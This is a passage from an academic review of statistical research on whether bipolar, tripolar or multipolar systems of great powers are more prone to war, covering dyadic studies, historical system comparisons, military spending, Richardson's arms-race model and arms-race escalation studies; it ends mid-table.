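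Bueno de Mesquita and Wayman both associate tightening blocs with twentieth-century wars, but they seem to contradict each other on the number of blocs. In a 1975 article, Bueno de Mesquita counted the pairs of poles that could interact. In the twentieth century, the number of pairs was positively correlated with the amount of war in the next five years (0.32), and an increase in that number over the previous five years was correlated more strongly (0.52).

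Wayman traces his disagreement with Bueno de Mesquita to which states each of them counted. Bueno de Mesquita counted every state, while Wayman counted only the major powers. Under Bueno de Mesquita's method, Finland and Mongolia formed a bloc in 1960. Adding it to the ten other blocs raised the number of possible interactions between blocs from 45 to 55, the same increase that NATO produced. By his measure, the 1950s were one of the four decades with the most multipolar alliances, while by Wayman's they were the most bipolar decade since the Napoleonic Wars. Wayman's choice seems better for a question about great powers, because a bloc of Finland and Mongolia is unlikely to have made war between the United States and the Soviet Union more likely.

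Other measures have the same problem. Wayman compared his index with eight published measures of how far states had divided into alliance blocs and found that some were unrelated and a few moved in opposite directions. Measures limited to the major powers mostly agreed with one another. If five studies support a hypothesis and five reject it, they may therefore be studies of different things, and counting them won't settle the question.

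### Tests on pairs of states

Many scholars have since moved from studying whole systems to studying pairs of states, or dyads. In a 2002 review of research on war, Jack Levy attributes the change partly to the finding that democracies rarely fight each other, which raised hopes that studying pairs would explain other things too. Pairs also provide a much larger sample than systems, which allows more precise tests.

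Organski and Jacek Kugler made the best-known early test in *The War Ledger* (1980). They followed pairs of leading powers since the late nineteenth century over periods of about twenty years. They counted two states as equal if the smaller economy was at least 80% the size of the larger, and checked whether one was overtaking the other.

| | Major war | No major war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 0 | 4 |
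| Equal, no overtaking | 0 | 6 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

All five cases of war fell in the bottom row. If they had been scattered at random over the twenty observations, this would happen less than 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the cases are independent, but they aren't, because they come from a handful of wars, including both world wars. Overtaking also led to war only half the time, so at best it is a dangerous condition that leads to war only in combination with something else, such as the dissatisfaction Organski had in mind.

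Larger studies have had similar results. In 1992 Bremer, a co-author of the 1972 study, examined about 200,000 pair-years (one pair-year is two states observed for one year) from 1816 to 1965. He found that war was less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger than the other. Kugler and Douglas Lemke's collection *Parity and War* (1996) extended the idea beyond the great powers to smaller states and regional rivalries, and its contributors mostly found parity more dangerous than preponderance. D. Scott Bennett and Allan Stam tested the idea alongside many rival explanations in *The Behavioral Origins of War* (2004) and again found parity riskier.

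This is better evidence than any on whole systems, and it counts against the simple idea that two equal states deter each other. However, in Powell's 1996 model, whether equality is safe depends on how the benefits are shared, and few of these studies measure that.

### Why pairs can't settle the question about systems

Every system contains several kinds of pair, so the danger of equal pairs doesn't show that one dominant power is safest, or that bipolarity must be dangerous because its two great powers are equal. Suppose that two equal states fight on average once a century and two unequal states once in 500 years. Both rates are invented, and every row of the table below has five states.

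| Five states | Equal pairs | Unequal pairs | Wars expected per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 10 | 0 | 10.0 |
| One giant, four equal lesser states | 6 | 4 | 6.8 |
| Two equal giants, three equal lesser states | 4 | 6 | 5.2 |
| Each clearly stronger than the next | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |

The system with two giants ranks as safer than the system with one, even though the two giants are an equal pair, because the single giant has four equal states below it. If wars between the two giants were ten times as deadly, the order would change again. The finding about pairs isn't enough to determine the ranking, which depends on the whole distribution of power and on which wars matter most.

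War between one pair of states can also draw in others. In 1914 the war began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which were far from equal in power, and it spread because each had stronger supporters. A study of pairs counts the first attack as an exception to the pattern that equally powerful states are more likely to fight, and Germany against Britain as a confirmation. *The Hazard of War* criticizes earlier work on democracy and peace, including Bremer's, for treating such observations as independent, even though wars continue from year to year and spread to other states. If four states fight three, there are twelve warring pairs but only one war.

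Growth in the number of states also distorts estimates of the risk of war per pair. There were fewer than 50 independent states in 1870 and more than 180 by the end of the twentieth century. Fifty states make 1,225 pairs and 180 make 16,110, most of them pairs like Bolivia and Botswana that have nothing to fight about. If the number of wars stayed the same, the risk per pair would fall by more than 90% without the world becoming more peaceful. *The Hazard of War* proposes using Cox regression to follow each pair in continuous time instead of pooling years that aren't comparable.

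Studying pairs of states doesn't make the effect of polarity easier to estimate, because polarity is the same for every pair in a given year. Comparing pairs within the same year therefore can't show its effect. Comparisons between years still depend on the few changes in polarity that have occurred, even with 200,000 pair-years, because thousands of pairs share each value. The large sample makes the estimate look far more certain than it is.

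Levy gives a different reason why the two literatures can disagree without either being wrong. Balance-of-power theorists usually think of power as armies on the European continent, while theorists of hegemony and power transition usually think of it as finance, trade and navies across the world. Europe might have been most peaceful when its armies were in balance, while the wider world was most peaceful with one leading naval and trading power. The most dangerous combination would then be a declining global leader and a rising land power in Europe, which fits the two world wars as well as the wars of Louis XIV and Napoleon. A single index of capabilities that combines armies, steel and people can't show this pattern.

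Charles Kegley and Gregory Raymond reviewed the debate in *Must We Fear a Post-Cold War Multipolar System?* (1992), when many people expected the Soviet collapse to produce several great powers. They concluded that the evidence did not show multipolar systems to be inherently more prone to war, and that much depended on how the powers conducted their alliances. Their research since the early 1980s had found that periods when governments regarded alliance promises as binding tended to be more peaceful. That finding is hard to reconcile with 1914, when governments kept their promises and were drawn into war by their allies.

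## Comparisons of whole state systems, from antiquity to the Cold War

Some scholars have gone further back in European history, or outside Europe, to find more systems to compare than the period since 1816 offers. They have to decide where each system begins and ends, which states were its poles, and which wars were large enough to count.

### Great powers and general wars since 1495

Jack Levy compiled a widely used list of Europe's great powers, which gives the years in which each state belonged to the top rank between 1495 and 1975. Goldstein, in *Data Analysis 3*, reprints it. The states on the list in seven selected years are:

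| Year | Great powers on Levy's list | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | France, England, Spain, Austrian Habsburgs, Ottoman Empire | 5 |
| 1530 | France, England, united Habsburg lands, Ottoman Empire | 4 |
| 1650 | France, England, Spain, Austrian Habsburgs, Ottoman Empire, Netherlands, Sweden | 7 |
| 1750 | France, Britain, Spain, Austria, Russia, Prussia | 6 |
| 1850 | France, Britain, Austria, Russia, Prussia | 5 |
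| 1910 | France, Britain, Austria-Hungary, Russia, Germany, Italy, United States, Japan | 8 |
| 1960 | France, Britain, West Germany, Soviet Union, United States, China | 6 |

The number of great powers on this list never falls below four, even during the Cold War. Anyone who uses the list to compare bipolar with multipolar periods therefore also has to judge which great powers were so much stronger than the rest that only they should count as poles.

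Scholars also disagree about which wars to count. Levy's *Theories of General War* (1985) compares several lists of what he calls general wars, which are roughly the same as central wars. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein leaves out the three major wars of Louis XIV, although they killed about 2.4 million people, more than the Thirty Years' War. Charles Doran leaves out the War of the Austrian Succession and the Seven Years' War, which together killed 1.4 million. Organski and Kugler require a general war to have more battle deaths than any earlier war, but two of the five wars on their list fail that test. Levy thought the choice of wars should depend on what each could have done to the system, because otherwise a failed bid for dominance might not count.

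Any comparison depends heavily on which wars are counted. Motin takes ten central wars from Levy for the years 1556 to 1945, or one every 39 years. The political scientist Joseph Nye also counts ten general wars since the modern state system developed. But Quincy Wright's shortest list has only the Thirty Years' War, the later wars of Louis XIV, the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars, and the two world wars. If these count as five wars, the rate is one every 78 years. The choice of list alone can therefore halve the estimated rate of war under multipolarity.

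### Haas's 21 subsystems

Michael Haas widened the sample by including regions outside Europe. His 1970 article, *International Subsystems*, divides the history of Europe, Asia and Hawaii into periods and treats each period as a separate case. He later deposited data on 21 of these cases, described in *International Subsystems, 1649-1963* (Haas 1984). He recorded the number of members, alliances and poles in each case and compared these numbers with lists of wars compiled by Wright and Lewis Richardson.

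Haas found more wars in subsystems with more poles. But those subsystems also tended to have more members, and therefore more pairs that could fight. With 21 cases, it is hard to tell the two effects apart. He also found that unipolar subsystems resembled bipolar ones, while tripolar subsystems resembled multipolar ones. If that is right, the important difference is between two powers and three, and adding a fourth or fifth matters less.

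The statistics behind this are fragile. One of Haas's analyses used 68 variables, which form 2,278 pairs. Even if none of them were related, about 114 pairs would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Haas also tried factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many variables, and it gave no significant weight to his codings of polarity. He preferred cluster analysis, which groups similar variables together, because it "does not bury the relationships one seeks to discover". That is a poor reason to choose a method, since a relationship that only one method finds may not exist.

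Five of the 21 cases, nearly a quarter, are successive periods in Hawaii. Haas treats mid-eighteenth-century Hawaii as tripolar, while Motin finds four major powers there.

### Mearsheimer's count for Europe, 1792 to 1990

Mearsheimer's 2001 book has fewer cases than Haas's article but a much clearer result. He sorted two centuries of European history into bipolar, balanced multipolar and unbalanced multipolar periods (unbalanced ones have a potential hegemon), and counted the wars that great powers fought in Europe.

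| | Bipolar | Balanced multipolar | Unbalanced multipolar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total years | 46 | 109 | 44 |
| Central wars | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Other wars between great powers | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Wars between a great and a minor power | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Years with a war | 1 (2%) | 20 (18%) | 35 (80%) |
| Military deaths | 10,000 | 1.2 million | 27 million |

The one war under bipolarity was the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956. The ranking matches his theory's prediction. Wars killed an average of over 600,000 soldiers a year under unbalanced multipolarity and about 11,000 under balanced multipolarity.

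However, the unbalanced periods are 1793 to 1815, 1903 to 1918, and 1939 to 1945. The first and third each match the dates of a central war to within a year. Only the second includes a substantial period, from 1903 to 1914, when Europe had a potential hegemon but no central war. The 80% figure therefore mostly shows that Mearsheimer recognised potential hegemons when they were already fighting their neighbours. He counts Nazi Germany as one only from 1939, although its neighbours had been worrying about it for years. To learn how dangerous a potential hegemon is, we would also need cases where one appeared and no great war followed.

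The evidence that bipolarity is safer doesn't have this problem, but it comes from a single bipolar period. Multipolarity covers 153 of the 199 years. If polarity made no difference and wars were independent, all nine wars between great powers, central or otherwise, would fall in the multipolar years about 9% of the time, and all three central wars would about 45% of the time. The absence of a third world war between 1945 and 1990 is therefore weak evidence about bipolarity, even before accounting for nuclear weapons.

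### Earlier periods with two great powers

Hopf (1991), in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, made a similar complaint about Waltz's evidence. Hopf looked for another period that had been both multipolar and bipolar, and chose Europe from 1495 to 1559. In that period Charles V inherited both Spain and the Austrian Habsburg lands, which turned two great powers into one. If bipolarity makes a system more stable, war should have declined, but Hopf found that instability stayed constant.

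He credits the offence-defence balance, which he defines more broadly than most scholars, to include military technology, leaders' strategic beliefs, and whether resources taken in war add to the conqueror's strength. A government that expects conquest to be easy and profitable has a reason to attack whether it has one rival or four.

Comparing two halves of the same period is a good design, because the region and most of the states stay the same. But the change in polarity is open to question. Levy's list drops from five great powers to four when the Habsburg lands unite, leaving the Habsburgs, France, England and the Ottoman Empire. If all four still mattered, Hopf's result is weak evidence about bipolarity. The Italian Wars also lasted, with interruptions, from 1494 to 1559. When a system is already at war for much of the time, a rise in the risk of war may barely show up in the record.

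Manus Midlarsky accepted Hopf's finding but explained it differently. Their exchange, *Polarity and International Stability* (Midlarsky and Hopf 1993), describes the sixteenth-century system as only marginally more stable after it became bipolar, a slightly weaker claim than Hopf's original one. Midlarsky argued that the effect of polarity depends on the scarcity of what states want from each other. This would explain why polarity hardly mattered in the sixteenth century, while conflict increased under multipolarity early in the seventeenth and twentieth centuries.

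An invented example shows how scarcity could make additional great powers more dangerous. If there are ten provinces to take, two powers can have five each, and five powers can have two each. If there are only two provinces, two powers can have one each, but three of the five powers get nothing and have a reason to fight for a share.

Hopf replied that the idea needed more development but might be compatible with his own. The two could be compatible, since provinces are worth fighting over only if they are both scarce and possible to take and keep. But scarcity is hard to measure without looking at the wars, and if scholars infer that a resource was scarce because states fought over it, they can't test the theory.

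Dale Copeland attacked the case for bipolarity more directly in *Neorealism and the Myth of Bipolar Stability* (1996). He argued that major wars usually begin when a leading military power expects to decline, and that bipolarity makes such a power more willing to fight. It has only one serious rival to defeat, and no third great power can stay out and gain while the two exhaust each other. In a multipolar system, a declining power might face a coalition, so it will usually attack only if it is clearly stronger than every other power.

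Copeland's bipolar cases are Sparta against Athens in 431 BC, Carthage against Rome in 218 BC, and France against the Habsburgs in 1521. All three led to major wars, and he thinks the state that started each war feared being overtaken. This is the preventive war of the bargaining models, and polarity affects how attractive it looks. His argument also suggests that the Cold War could have led to a major war if one superpower had expected a steep decline while it still had a chance of winning.

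Three wars are enough to refute the claim that bipolarity is safe by nature. They can't show how often bipolar systems have major wars, because that also depends on how many had none. Scholars also disagree about whether these systems were bipolar. Wayman classifies the Greek system as multipolar, and Levy lists four great powers in 1521. The French case also overlaps with Hopf's period, so the two studies partly rely on the same evidence.

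Motin's *Polarity and War* (2020) tries to measure the rate of central wars under bipolarity by describing all the known bipolar systems in history. It covers six systems and 1,015 years, with a central war about every 35 years, close to the rate of one every 39 years for multipolar Europe. In a larger dataset that Motin published two years later, central wars occurred once every 31 years under bipolarity and once every 85 under multipolarity, so they were almost three times as frequent under bipolarity.

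| Years per central war | First comparison | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar | 35 | 31 |
| Multipolar | 39 | 85 |

The bipolar figure barely changes, while the multipolar figure more than doubles. Europe after 1556 may have been unusually violent for a multipolar system, in which case the usual European evidence exaggerates the danger of many powers. Or the records of other multipolar systems may leave out some of their wars, in which case the larger dataset understates that danger.

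### Three powers in the ancient world

The same problems affect Motin's 2024 study of tripolarity, which uses central wars because smaller ones are often missing from ancient records. He examined three systems:

| System | Years | Poles, strongest first | Central wars | Years per war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean, 281–202 BC | 80 | Egypt, Seleucid Empire, Macedon | 4 | 20 |
| China, AD 214–264 (Three Kingdoms) | 51 | Wei, Wu, Shu | 3 | 17 |
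| China, AD 535–577 | 43 | Eastern Wei, Liang, Western Wei | 2 | 22 |

The order of the poles changed during both Chinese periods, and the table gives the ranking that held for most of the second period and at the start of the third. Altogether there were nine central wars in 174 years, or about one every 19 years. Motin concludes that tripolarity is far more violent than bipolarity or multipolarity.

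The cases give some support both to the view that a third power rescues the victim and to the view that it joins the attacker. Wei was by far the strongest of the Three Kingdoms, with about 35 million people to Wu's 9.5 million and Shu's 5.5 million. In 217 Wu declared nominal allegiance to Wei, which left it free to deal with Shu. When Shu attacked Wei in 219, Wu seized Shu's eastern territories. After that quarrel, Wu and Shu allied against Wei and stayed allies until Wei conquered Shu in 263–264. The alliance protected both for decades but didn't prevent repeated wars.

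Motin is more clearly right about what happens when a pole collapses. As Shu fell, Wu rushed troops towards it to take what it could before Wei did. After a rebellion weakened the southern state of Liang in 548, both northern states took territory from it. Late in 203 BC, Macedon and the Seleucid Empire secretly agreed to divide Egypt, which was in a civil war. Egypt and several Greek cities then asked Rome for help, and the Roman intervention ended the system.

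The difference in the rate of war is less certain. If tripolar and multipolar systems were equally prone to central war, each of the 19 wars would have a 31% chance of falling in the tripolar years, which make up 174 of the 563 years in the comparison with Europe between 1556 and 1945. On average about six would fall in those years, and nine or more would do so about 10% of the time. That is suggestive but falls short of the usual 5% standard. The tripolar rate could plausibly be anything from slightly lower than the multipolar one to about five times as high.

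Small decisions about what to count change this result:

| Change | Chance of a gap at least this large |
|---|---|
| Motin's count of nine wars | 10% |
| Count the Three Kingdoms period as one long war | 25% |
| Add the Fifth Syrian War, which began in 202 BC | 6% |
| Add three more European wars (1859, 1866 and 1870) | 21% |

Motin himself says the fighting among the Three Kingdoms was so continuous that it could count as a single conflict. He leaves out the Fifth Syrian War, in which Macedon and the Seleucids attacked Egypt, because he ends the tripolar period when that war starts. Yet he includes the wars that ended the two Chinese systems. He also omits a war between Egypt and Macedon in the 260s BC because it didn't threaten the survival of either state. Adding it would have the same effect as adding the Fifth Syrian War.

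The last row of the table reflects a more serious problem with the definition. A central war has to involve most of the great powers. With three powers, any two make a majority, so a hard war between Egypt and the Seleucid Empire qualifies without Macedon. With six powers, a war needs four of them. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 brought down the French emperor but doesn't qualify, because only two great powers fought in it. The definition therefore produces some of the gap between tripolar and multipolar systems. Adding only the wars that France, Austria and Prussia fought in 1859, 1866 and 1870 doubles the probability that the remaining gap is chance, and Europe had other wars of this kind before 1815.

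But the gap is much larger if we use the larger dataset's multipolar rate of one war every 85 years. Only about two wars would then be expected in 174 years, and if that rate is exact, the probability of nine or more is less than one in a thousand. The strength of the evidence against tripolarity depends mostly on which multipolar systems tripolarity is compared with.

All these calculations also assume that the wars were independent, which they weren't. The same two dynasties fought all four Mediterranean wars, largely over the same region, so the study has closer to three independent observations than nine.

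Motin chose three systems that differed in geography, weapons, culture and government, so that polarity would be the most likely explanation for anything they had in common. But each system also consisted of the remains of a broken empire that its rulers wanted to reunite. The three Mediterranean kingdoms came out of Alexander the Great's conquests, and all of them hoped to restore his empire. The rulers of the Three Kingdoms claimed to be emperors of all China, and the sixth-century states also wanted to reunify it. Governments that each claim the whole have less room for compromise than governments that only want a better border. Some or all of the violence may therefore have come from those claims, and a tripolar system of states that didn't want each other's territory could be much calmer.

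Motin had few other cases to choose from, and his definition of a great power excluded several that other scholars use. Some count the second half of the Cold War as tripolar, with China as the third pole, but he rejects this because China lacked an assured second-strike capability. Including 1970 to 1989 would add 20 years without a central war and lower the rate only slightly, to one central war every 22 years. He also rejects Schweller's view that the late 1930s were tripolar, because he considers France to have been as strong as Germany. David Wilkinson and Nerses Kopalyan identify eight tripolar systems in the ancient Near East, India and medieval Europe, but they define poles differently. Motin left out several more tripolar systems because they lasted only a few years. If war destroyed them, excluding them makes tripolarity look safer than it was.

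His most surprising finding is that the second-strongest power started seven of the nine wars, the strongest started two, and the weakest started none. If each of the three had been equally likely to start a war, the chance of one particular power starting at least seven would be under 1%. Motin didn't predict this result, so the fairer figure is the chance of any of the three starting that many, which is about 2.5%. He suggests that the second-strongest power has the most to gain from destroying the leader, and that it can count on the weakest not to help the leader, because the weakest fears being next. The weakest power has an interest in the survival of all three, which fits its having started no wars.

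The second power in this pattern resembles Organski's challenger, but it was often much weaker than the first. Wu, for example, had fewer than half as many soldiers as Wei. The finding also depends on which state counts as second. Motin ranks Egypt above the Seleucid Empire, and Egypt had more revenue, a slightly larger army and a far stronger navy. But the Seleucid Empire had about 14 million people to Egypt's seven million. If the ranking were based on population, the three wars the Seleucids started would count as wars by the strongest power, and the one Egypt started as a war by the second. The second power's total would fall from seven to five, which would happen by chance about 14% of the time.

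## Military spending under different distributions of power

Great wars are rare, but great powers buy weapons every year, so military spending provides much more data to compare with the number of great powers. In theory, having more great powers could raise or lower spending. A state with more rivals has more forces to match, but it also has more potential allies, whose armies can replace forces it would otherwise have to pay for.

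### What the great powers have spent

The table below gives military spending as a percentage of national income. The averages up to 1938 come from Eloranta's thesis, *The Demand for External Security by Domestic Choices* (2002). The American average for the Cold War comes from Eloranta and Hoffman's *Cliometric Approaches to War*, and the last two columns come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026).

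| | 1870–1913 (multipolar) | 1920–1938 (multipolar) | Cold War (bipolar) | 2016 (unipolar) | 2025 (disputed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.7 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Russia or Soviet Union | 3.9 | 7.1 | no agreed figure | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Britain | 2.6 | 3.0 | – | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| France | 3.7 | 4.3 | – | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Germany | 2.6 | 3.3 | – | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Italy | 2.8 | 4.4 | – | 1.3 | 1.9 |
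| Japan | 5.0 | 5.7 | – | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Austria-Hungary | 3.5 | – | – | – | – |
| China | – | – | – | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Eloranta warns that the series' interwar figures for Germany, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union are weaker than the rest, and SIPRI's figures for China and Russia are estimates. The 2016 column uses a single year to represent the whole period after the Cold War, although the American burden was about 3% in the late 1990s and nearly 5% around 2010, when the United States was fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq.

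The Cold War column covers only the two poles, and the Soviet figure is the most serious gap. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the Soviet military burden, from 6–8% to 11–13%, mostly because it revised its view of what Soviet weapons cost, not how many there were. Eloranta and Hoffman put Soviet spending in the 1950s at 60–70% of the American level. If the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one, which is probably an overestimate, the Soviet burden was 1.2 to 1.4 times the American one.

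Historical spending figures don't suggest that more poles mean heavier military burdens. Eight great powers spent an average of 3.1% of their income on arms between 1870 and 1913. The United States spent more than twice that share during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union spent more still. Burdens also varied greatly while the number of poles stayed much the same. Germany's rose from 1.6% in 1933 to 18.9% in 1938, and Japan's reached 22.7% that year. The American burden exceeded 10% in 1952–1954, during and just after the Korean War, and then fell, although the system was bipolar throughout.

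Comparing military spending as a share of income across a century also understates how heavy the earlier burdens were, because poor countries need most of their income to keep their people alive. If subsistence costs $700 a person, a country with an income of $1,000 a person that spends 3% of it on arms is using 10% of what is left after subsistence. For a country with an income of $50,000 a person that spends the same share, the figure is barely above 3%. Our World in Data (2025) explains that poor states' burdens look much heavier on a measure of this kind. Using such a measure would therefore shrink the gap between the Cold War and the years before 1914, though by how much is unclear. Governments after 1945 could also tax far more of their citizens' income than governments in 1900 could, which would have allowed heavier burdens under any number of great powers.

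### Why spending and war can diverge

High military spending doesn't mean that war is near. The great powers went to war in 1914 after four decades of spending about 3% of GDP, while the United States and the Soviet Union spent far more and never fought each other directly. If weapons deter attack, some of that spending may have helped to keep the peace. Some of it also went to keeping armies the same size as soldiers became more expensive to equip. Eloranta and Hoffman cite an estimate that new technology raised the real cost per soldier by about 5.5% a year after the Second World War, a rate that doubles the cost every 13 years.

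Military spending as a share of GDP, known as the military burden, can also stay flat while a country arms quickly. China's military spending rose by 62% in real terms between 2016 and 2025, but its economy grew about as fast, so its burden was 1.7% in both years. A planner in Tokyo or Washington presumably cares more about the 62% increase than about the burden. Japan raised its own spending by 61% over the same period.

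War itself also drives up military spending. Ukraine's rose from 3.7% of GDP in 2016 to about 40% in 2025, so a study that compared spending and wars in the same year would find a strong link without showing what started the fighting. A fall in spending can also mislead, because SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor. American spending dropped by 7.5% in 2025, mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine.

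### Arming alone or relying on allies

Waltz pointed out that two superpowers have to rely on their own resources, which is a reason to expect heavier military burdens with two poles than with several. With five great powers, a state that falls behind can form an alliance instead of building another fleet.

The American figures fit this, but America's allies contributed more than the argument implies. Eloranta and Hoffman report that NATO outspent the Warsaw Pact by two to one in the 1970s and early 1980s, and that the Soviet Union briefly outspent the United States in the 1970s. Both can be true of the same years only if America's allies together spent at least as much as America did. That seems too high, so one of the estimates is probably wrong, but the allies' spending can't have been negligible. In 2025 NATO's European members spent $559 billion, or 59% of the American total.

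Alliances didn't always save money in multipolar systems. France signed alliances with Belgium in 1920, Poland in 1921 and Czechoslovakia in 1924, yet its average military burden between the wars was higher than before 1914 and well above Britain's. Eloranta thinks that by the 1930s these allies had become more of a liability than a help. Britain avoided such commitments on the continent. From 1919 to 1932 its planners also assumed that it would not fight another major power within ten years, and this assumption probably did more to hold down spending than the number of great powers did.

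Allies can also spend less because another country protects them. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser made this argument in 1966, treating deterrence as a public good that protects every ally, whether or not it has paid. Suppose one country has an income of 900, another has an income of 100, and each would spend 5% on deterrence if it were alone. The large country buys 45 units. That is nine times the 5 units the small country would have bought, so the small country has little reason to add more. It looks like a free rider, but it is responding sensibly to its ally's choice.

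Olson and Zeckhauser found that in 1964 NATO members with larger economies spent a larger share of their national income on defence. Later studies, which Eloranta and Hoffman summarise, found that this relationship stopped being statistically significant after 1966. The usual explanation is that NATO came to rely less on the threat of an immediate nuclear response and more on conventional forces. A nuclear threat can cover every ally at once, whereas a tank division in Germany does little to protect Norway, so members had to provide more of their own defence.

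Small states spent less even when no superpower was protecting them, so a light burden isn't proof of free riding. Between 1870 and 1913 the smaller European states in Eloranta's data averaged 2.3%, or 1.9% without Norway, whose burden was unusually high. Several of them, including Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway, then cut their burdens sharply after 1918, although the League of Nations couldn't credibly promise to defend them. Geography matters too, as NATO's recent figures suggest:

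| Burden (%) | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Poland | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Denmark | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Norway | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Spain | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Canada | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Poland, Denmark and Norway now spend a larger share of GDP on their militaries than the United States does. Location may explain some of the increase, since Poland and Norway border Russia, while Spain and Canada are further from the war in Ukraine. Some of it may also reflect doubts about whether the United States would defend its allies, which would give them less reason to free ride.

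A dominant state has no equal to match, so it could in principle spend very little on its military, but the United States has spent heavily. In 2025 it accounted for a third of the world's military spending and spent 2.8 times as much as China. In 2016 its military burden, or spending as a share of GDP, was more than twice the average of its allies Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. After 1991 its burden depended mostly on how much it wanted to do abroad. Monteiro's strategies of dominance and disengagement describe this choice.

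A leading state's restraint can also raise military spending elsewhere. Eloranta's (2007) study of sixteen countries, *From the great illusion to the Great War*, found that British and American restraint before 1914 encouraged other states to spend more. If those states had seen Britain and the United States mainly as threats, they should have spent less. The result makes more sense if some of them had hoped for protection and had to make up the shortfall themselves.

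### Richardson's model with more than two states

Lewis Richardson, a British mathematician and pacifist, modeled arms races with a set of simple equations. In a version for any number of states, three terms determine how much a state's spending changes each year. Each unit that a rival spends raises the change by *k*. Each unit that the state itself spends lowers it by *a*, because arms are costly. A standing grievance adds *g* regardless of what other states do.

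If *n* identical states are all rivals and each spends *x*, the yearly change in each state's spending is (*n* − 1)*kx* − *ax* + *g*. Spending stops changing when this is zero, which gives a steady level of

*x* = *g* / (*a* − (*n* − 1)*k*).

If *a* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.1, each state's spending levels off at *g*/0.2, or 5*g*, with two states and at *g*/0.1, or 10*g*, with three. With four, the increase prompted by three rivals exactly offsets the reduction due to cost, so each state's spending rises by *g* every year indefinitely. With five, the yearly increases grow over time.

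This is the strongest argument that more poles mean heavier burdens, but it depends on each state reacting to every rival as strongly as it would to a single one. Wayman notes that Deutsch and Singer expected divided attention to slow this kind of arms race. If a state splits a fixed amount of attention evenly among its rivals, its reaction to each is *k*/(*n* − 1). Its total reaction is then *k* regardless of *n*, and each state settles at *g*/(*a* − *k*), or 5*g*.

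Alliances have a similar effect. Suppose an ally's weapons reduce a state's need to arm by as much as a rival's weapons increase it. With four states in two pairs, each has two rivals and one ally, so the net pull is again *k* and each state settles at 5*g*. The same holds for any two blocs of equal size.

| Steady spending per state | Two states | Three states | Four states |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rivals, full attention to each | 5*g* | 10*g* | None |
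| All rivals, attention divided | 5*g* | 5*g* | 5*g* |
| Two blocs, allies' arms count in full | 5*g* | 4*g* for each ally, 6*g* for the state alone | 5*g* |
| Two blocs, allies' arms count for nothing | 5*g* | 5.7*g* for each ally, 7.1*g* for the state alone | 10*g* |

The number of rivals therefore matters a great deal in one version of the model and not at all in others. The years before 1914 are evidence against the first row. Eight great powers armed alongside each other for more than four decades, and although their total spending rose in real terms, their military burdens did not grow out of control. Under the first row, eight mutual rivals reach a steady level only if *k* is less than a seventh of *a*. Either the powers reacted weakly to each rival, or divided attention or alliances offset much of the pressure to arm.

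Richardson's model leaves out differences in size and grievance between states, and the fact that cost restrains military spending less as an economy grows. Its states only react, whereas real governments also plan ahead. Rearmament in the 1930s, for example, is hard to describe as a reaction, because Germany led it.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Even if more poles meant more arms, that would make war more likely only if arms races lead to war. In 1979 Michael Wallace compared serious disputes between major powers that followed an arms race with those that did not. He multiplied the two sides' growth rates in military spending, intending a high score to show that both were arming fast. His results were striking, and later debate has mostly been about whether they were right.

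| | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Paul Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Susan Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data on strategic rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's results and found problems with his method. Wallace had multiplied the two sides' growth rates, which can count a one-sided build-up as a race, because growth of 30% and 3% gives the same product as about 9.5% on each side. He had also split the world wars into many pairs of states and counted each pair as a separate war. With different coding, Diehl found a difference too small to rule out chance, and most of the wars in his data did not follow an arms race.

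Sample tried to settle the matter in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* by testing several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes. She found a positive and significant link between arms races and escalation to war whichever measure and set she used, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. The table shows her results using Diehl's measure. The link is much weaker than Wallace's, however, because about three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race ended without a war. The newer data show a similar gap between disputes that followed an arms race and those that did not, though their measure of arms races is provisional.

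All these studies start with disputes that occurred. If an arms race deters a state from starting a dispute, that success is missing from the data, so the figures may make arms races look more dangerous than they are.

A more serious objection is that states arm because they already expect to fight. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample that scholars still had to establish whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. The link is direct if the race itself makes governments more willing to fight. It is indirect if the race leads to war through something else, such as a shift in power that tempts the side falling behind to attack early. It is spurious if a third factor causes both.

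An invented example shows how arms races could be linked to war without causing it. Suppose that 30% of 100 territorial disputes become wars, compared with 5% of 300 other disputes. Half of the territorial disputes follow an arms race, but only a tenth of the others do, and arms races have no effect on whether a dispute becomes a war. In this example, 21% of the disputes that follow an arms race become wars, against 9% of the rest, which is close to what Sample found. Comparing disputes over the same kind of issue would help to separate the two explanations, but Sample's data for major powers include only 31 wars, so each comparison would rest on a few cases.

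## Rival explanations and the rarity of great wars

Bipolarity and peace may share a cause, as arms races and wars may. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades after 1945, when the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, the "long peace". Waltz and Mearsheimer took that peace as their main evidence that two great powers are safer than several. But much else changed in 1945 besides the number of great powers, and Hopf objected that Waltz had ignored other explanations, such as the offence-defence balance.

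### What else changed in 1945

| | 1914–1945 | 1945–1991 | Since 1991 |
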